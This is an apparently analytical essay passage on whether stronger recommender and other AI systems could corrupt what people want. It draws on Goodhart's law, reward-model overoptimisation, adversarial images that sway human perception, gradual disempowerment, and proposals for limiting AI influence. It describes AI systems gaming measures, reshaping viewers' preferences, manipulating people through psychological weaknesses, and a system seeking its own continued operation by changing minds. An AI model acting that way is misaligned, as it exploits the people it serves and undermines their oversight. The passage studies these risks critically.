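A company that compared scores with true value for ordinary videos would find that they differ by at most 2.5 per cent, and might reasonably ignore the cubic term. Optimisation would also help at first, since a video scoring 18 is worth more than twice as much as the best ordinary one. At higher scores the true value falls, and a video scoring 40 would leave the viewer far worse off than watching nothing.

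In this example one formula holds throughout, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship between the score and the true value changes at a threshold. Say the true value equals the score up to 10, and the score minus 15 above that. Raising the score from 10 to 12 then lowers the true value for the viewer from 10 to −3, and results below the threshold would give no sign of the drop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as especially worrying because they can come with little or no warning. But a system strong enough to reach a score of 30 would give this viewer a true value of 15, so more optimisation isn't always worse.

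The size of rare errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often that gap is enormous. In the earlier example of an assistant searching strange options, the errors followed a bell curve, and the top-rated strange option was still better than a random one. Longer tails could remove even that benefit, but nobody has measured these tails for a feed.

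An optimiser's surroundings also limit how much damage it can do. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a world whose value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, with resources limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Someone who starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and beauty at its minimum of 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, the total would rise slightly from 4. If beauty could drop to −3, the total would end at only 1.3. A viewer who will always close the app to sleep and see her friends sets a similar minimum, and a system that could wear down those habits would lower it.

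None of these examples requires the viewer's wants to change. *Goodhart Taxonomy* cites people's liking for sugar, which now makes them less healthy although the liking hasn't changed. The extremal form therefore predicts growing harm, but not that people's wants will change more. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form is closer to the third premise. It covers cases where someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises marks by altering them. A feed that makes its viewers easier to please raises its score in a similar way. A stronger system would do more of this only if changing viewers were easier than finding better videos.

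Language models have shown a similar rise and fall when researchers trained them hard to score well on a learned measure of quality. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and that its results may not hold for models that can.

### Altered pictures

People may have weaknesses that only a strong optimiser would find, and some of the best evidence on this question comes from vision. In the adversarial examples that Dai compared to human errors, a network can mistake an elephant for a clock after changes to an image that people see as, at most, a little noise.

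Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes affect people as well. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to push networks towards a different wrong answer. They answered a question such as which of two omelettes was more like a cat, and could look for as long as they liked first. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version that the alteration favoured 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A network that was not used to design the alterations picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. Bigger alterations swayed people more, though in a separate test people made few mistakes about what a picture showed.

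*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* had earlier found that people's agreement with networks fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against guesswork by asking different questions about the same pair of pictures, and people's choices changed with the question. The effect they found is probably real but tiny.

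A better model of human vision produced a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed alterations using networks they had trained not to be fooled by such changes. This training makes networks respond more like people. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest alterations, they misidentified the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers designed alterations to make people see a particular animal, participants chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

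These results support the third premise more directly than Goodhart's law does, because a more accurate model of people revealed weaknesses that a cruder one had missed. The trend reversed with networks trained to resist even larger alterations, which were less effective at disrupting what people saw. The experiments also changed what people saw, not what they wanted. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use the method to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

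### Culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the third premise to whole societies. It treats ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. Every variant has so far needed people to carry it, which has limited the harm it could do, since a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, a harmful variant could keep spreading even after it stopped doing people any good.

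Kulveit and colleagues also think AI will speed up the competition. Societies took decades to recognise the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and to develop cultural "antibodies" against them. AI could produce and test new variants faster than people learn to recognise them, possibly leading to superstimuli far more potent than today's social media.

Their early example of machine-friendly culture is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. People spread it because they found it entertaining, so it doesn't show that a cultural pattern can survive without human interest.

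Kulveit and colleagues accept that the old limit was never very tight. Cigarettes killed many of their users, yet new people took up smoking for generations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. A public backlash that slowed AI down would break that assumption.

### What might hold the effect down

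Existing tastes may limit how appealing a stimulus can become. People like added sugar only up to a "bliss point", the warmest chatbot put people off, and six months of sweeter food did not make people like sweetness more. A stronger optimiser could find each person's peak more exactly, but it would gain little if liking barely changes near the peak. However, this limit applies only to the quality that a designer is varying, and a new kind of stimulus may have a higher peak.

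Persuasion may also have diminishing returns. In the largest trial of political chatbots, using ten times as much computing power for training made a chatbot less than 2 points more persuasive. But the difference between the newer and older versions of GPT-4o was larger than that, so developers can also make chatbots more persuasive in other ways.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that existing tests mostly ask people to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or to make a small one, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have refuted their predictions about persuasion and forecasting, or soon will.

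The large persuasion trials can't settle this because they measured opinions. Companion chatbots did keep people talking after they had said goodbye, but only for a minute or two. The prediction also leaves out part of the corruption charge, because a feed that changed what someone saw as her interests would not have to persuade her to act against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. This would give institutions time to adapt. But a platform can give its existing users a stronger ranker overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as a case where the usual safeguards arguably fell short, because companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendations, the market did not correct them and regulators were slow. One reason they give is that it is very hard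 to trace a harm to a feed. The first jury verdicts against Meta came in 2026, eight years after the redesign that gave comments so much weight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that they don't think adapting to AI is trivial.

Users could also have AI working for them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, for example by helping software companies find flaws before attackers do. The browser extension that moved hostile posts down people's X feeds was a simple defence of this kind, and it worked without X's help. A better defence would depend on knowing what the user would want without the feed's influence, and Dai's objection that manipulation is easier to measure than to define applies here too.

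A stronger system need not optimise for engagement. Feeds do so largely because advertisers pay for attention. A protein-design system's score doesn't rise when people acquire new wants, and an assistant sold by subscription might do best by finishing its work quickly. Feeds are therefore evidence about systems scored on human responses, not about powerful AI in general. But a system seeking votes, sales or its own continued operation could also gain by changing people's minds.

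### Which influences an AI should discount

If AI can change what people want even moderately, anyone designing it to serve people has to decide which wants count. Serving current preferences means accepting whatever changes earlier systems have made to them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system which satisfies preferences it has itself produced is shaping people rather than serving them. Relying on people's later approval has the flaw Carroll and colleagues found in their "final reward" objective, because a system that succeeds in changing people's preferences can also lead them to approve of the change.

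*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a standard meant to be better than either. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to these conditions, and has the AI act only where most people, idealised this way, would want the same thing.

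Idealising people would undo some of a feed's effects but not others. A woman who scrolls for longer than she planned would stop if she had better self-control. A man who fears crime because of misleading posts would fear it less if he knew the figures. But someone who has come to care less about his friends may have no false beliefs and no urge to resist, so more knowledge and self-control might not make him care again. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that after such a change the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so a designer has to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones. Yudkowsky's reference to the people we wish we were would help only if this person still wished he cared about his friends, and the feed could have changed that wish too.

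Idealisation is also a form of influence. To predict what a person would think after hearing every argument, the AI has to decide how to present the arguments, and a bad but very persuasive argument could determine the result. Some writers doubt that there is a single answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) does not consider the idea very useful, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

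Several proposals set rules for influence directly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) limits the means of influence, with a written principle that people should be influenced only by evidence, demonstration and sound argument, and not through their psychological weaknesses. This would rule out a slot machine that plays a winning tune on a losing spin. A feed of accurate posts that all supported one side might pass, but a companion principle calls for several perspectives and forbids undisclosed nudging. Neither principle gives much guidance on acquired tastes, such as a love of a particular song, because people don't acquire them through argument.

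Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, look at how a person's preferences develop over time. They would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within several limits, including these:

- **Inner coherence:** The AI may not create more than a set amount of conflict between the person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** The person must not, at the end, strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
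- **Bounded manipulation:** The AI may shift the person's preferences and beliefs only so far.

Suppose a gambler wants to play every night but wishes he didn't. An AI could resolve the conflict by helping him stop or by removing his wish to stop, and if it removed the wish, he might well endorse the change afterwards. The limit on manipulation would have to rule this out, and somebody would have to decide how large a shift in preferences to allow.

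*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no preference can override. It objects that Yudkowsky's standard depends at every level on what people want, so an AI following it would deceive people out of kindness if it concluded that idealised people would approve. The minimum standards don't depend on knowing what anyone's uncorrupted wants are, and outsiders can already check accuracy and competence against the facts. But a game could meet the standards for honesty and competence and still take over someone's life.

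Rules are also needed for how people report their values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that people asked what they value often answer with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a group or stand for a complex view about child welfare. It recommends recording values in a more structured form, so that an AI can tell a slogan from the concern behind it. This would make it harder for whoever popularised the slogan to steer the AI, but it would not help if the concern itself had changed.

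*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* adds that people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, even when the decisions are made by an AI that could predict every effect of its actions. For a feed, that would mean giving users a way to contest how it was changing them. They could use it only if the platform measured those changes and told them about the results.
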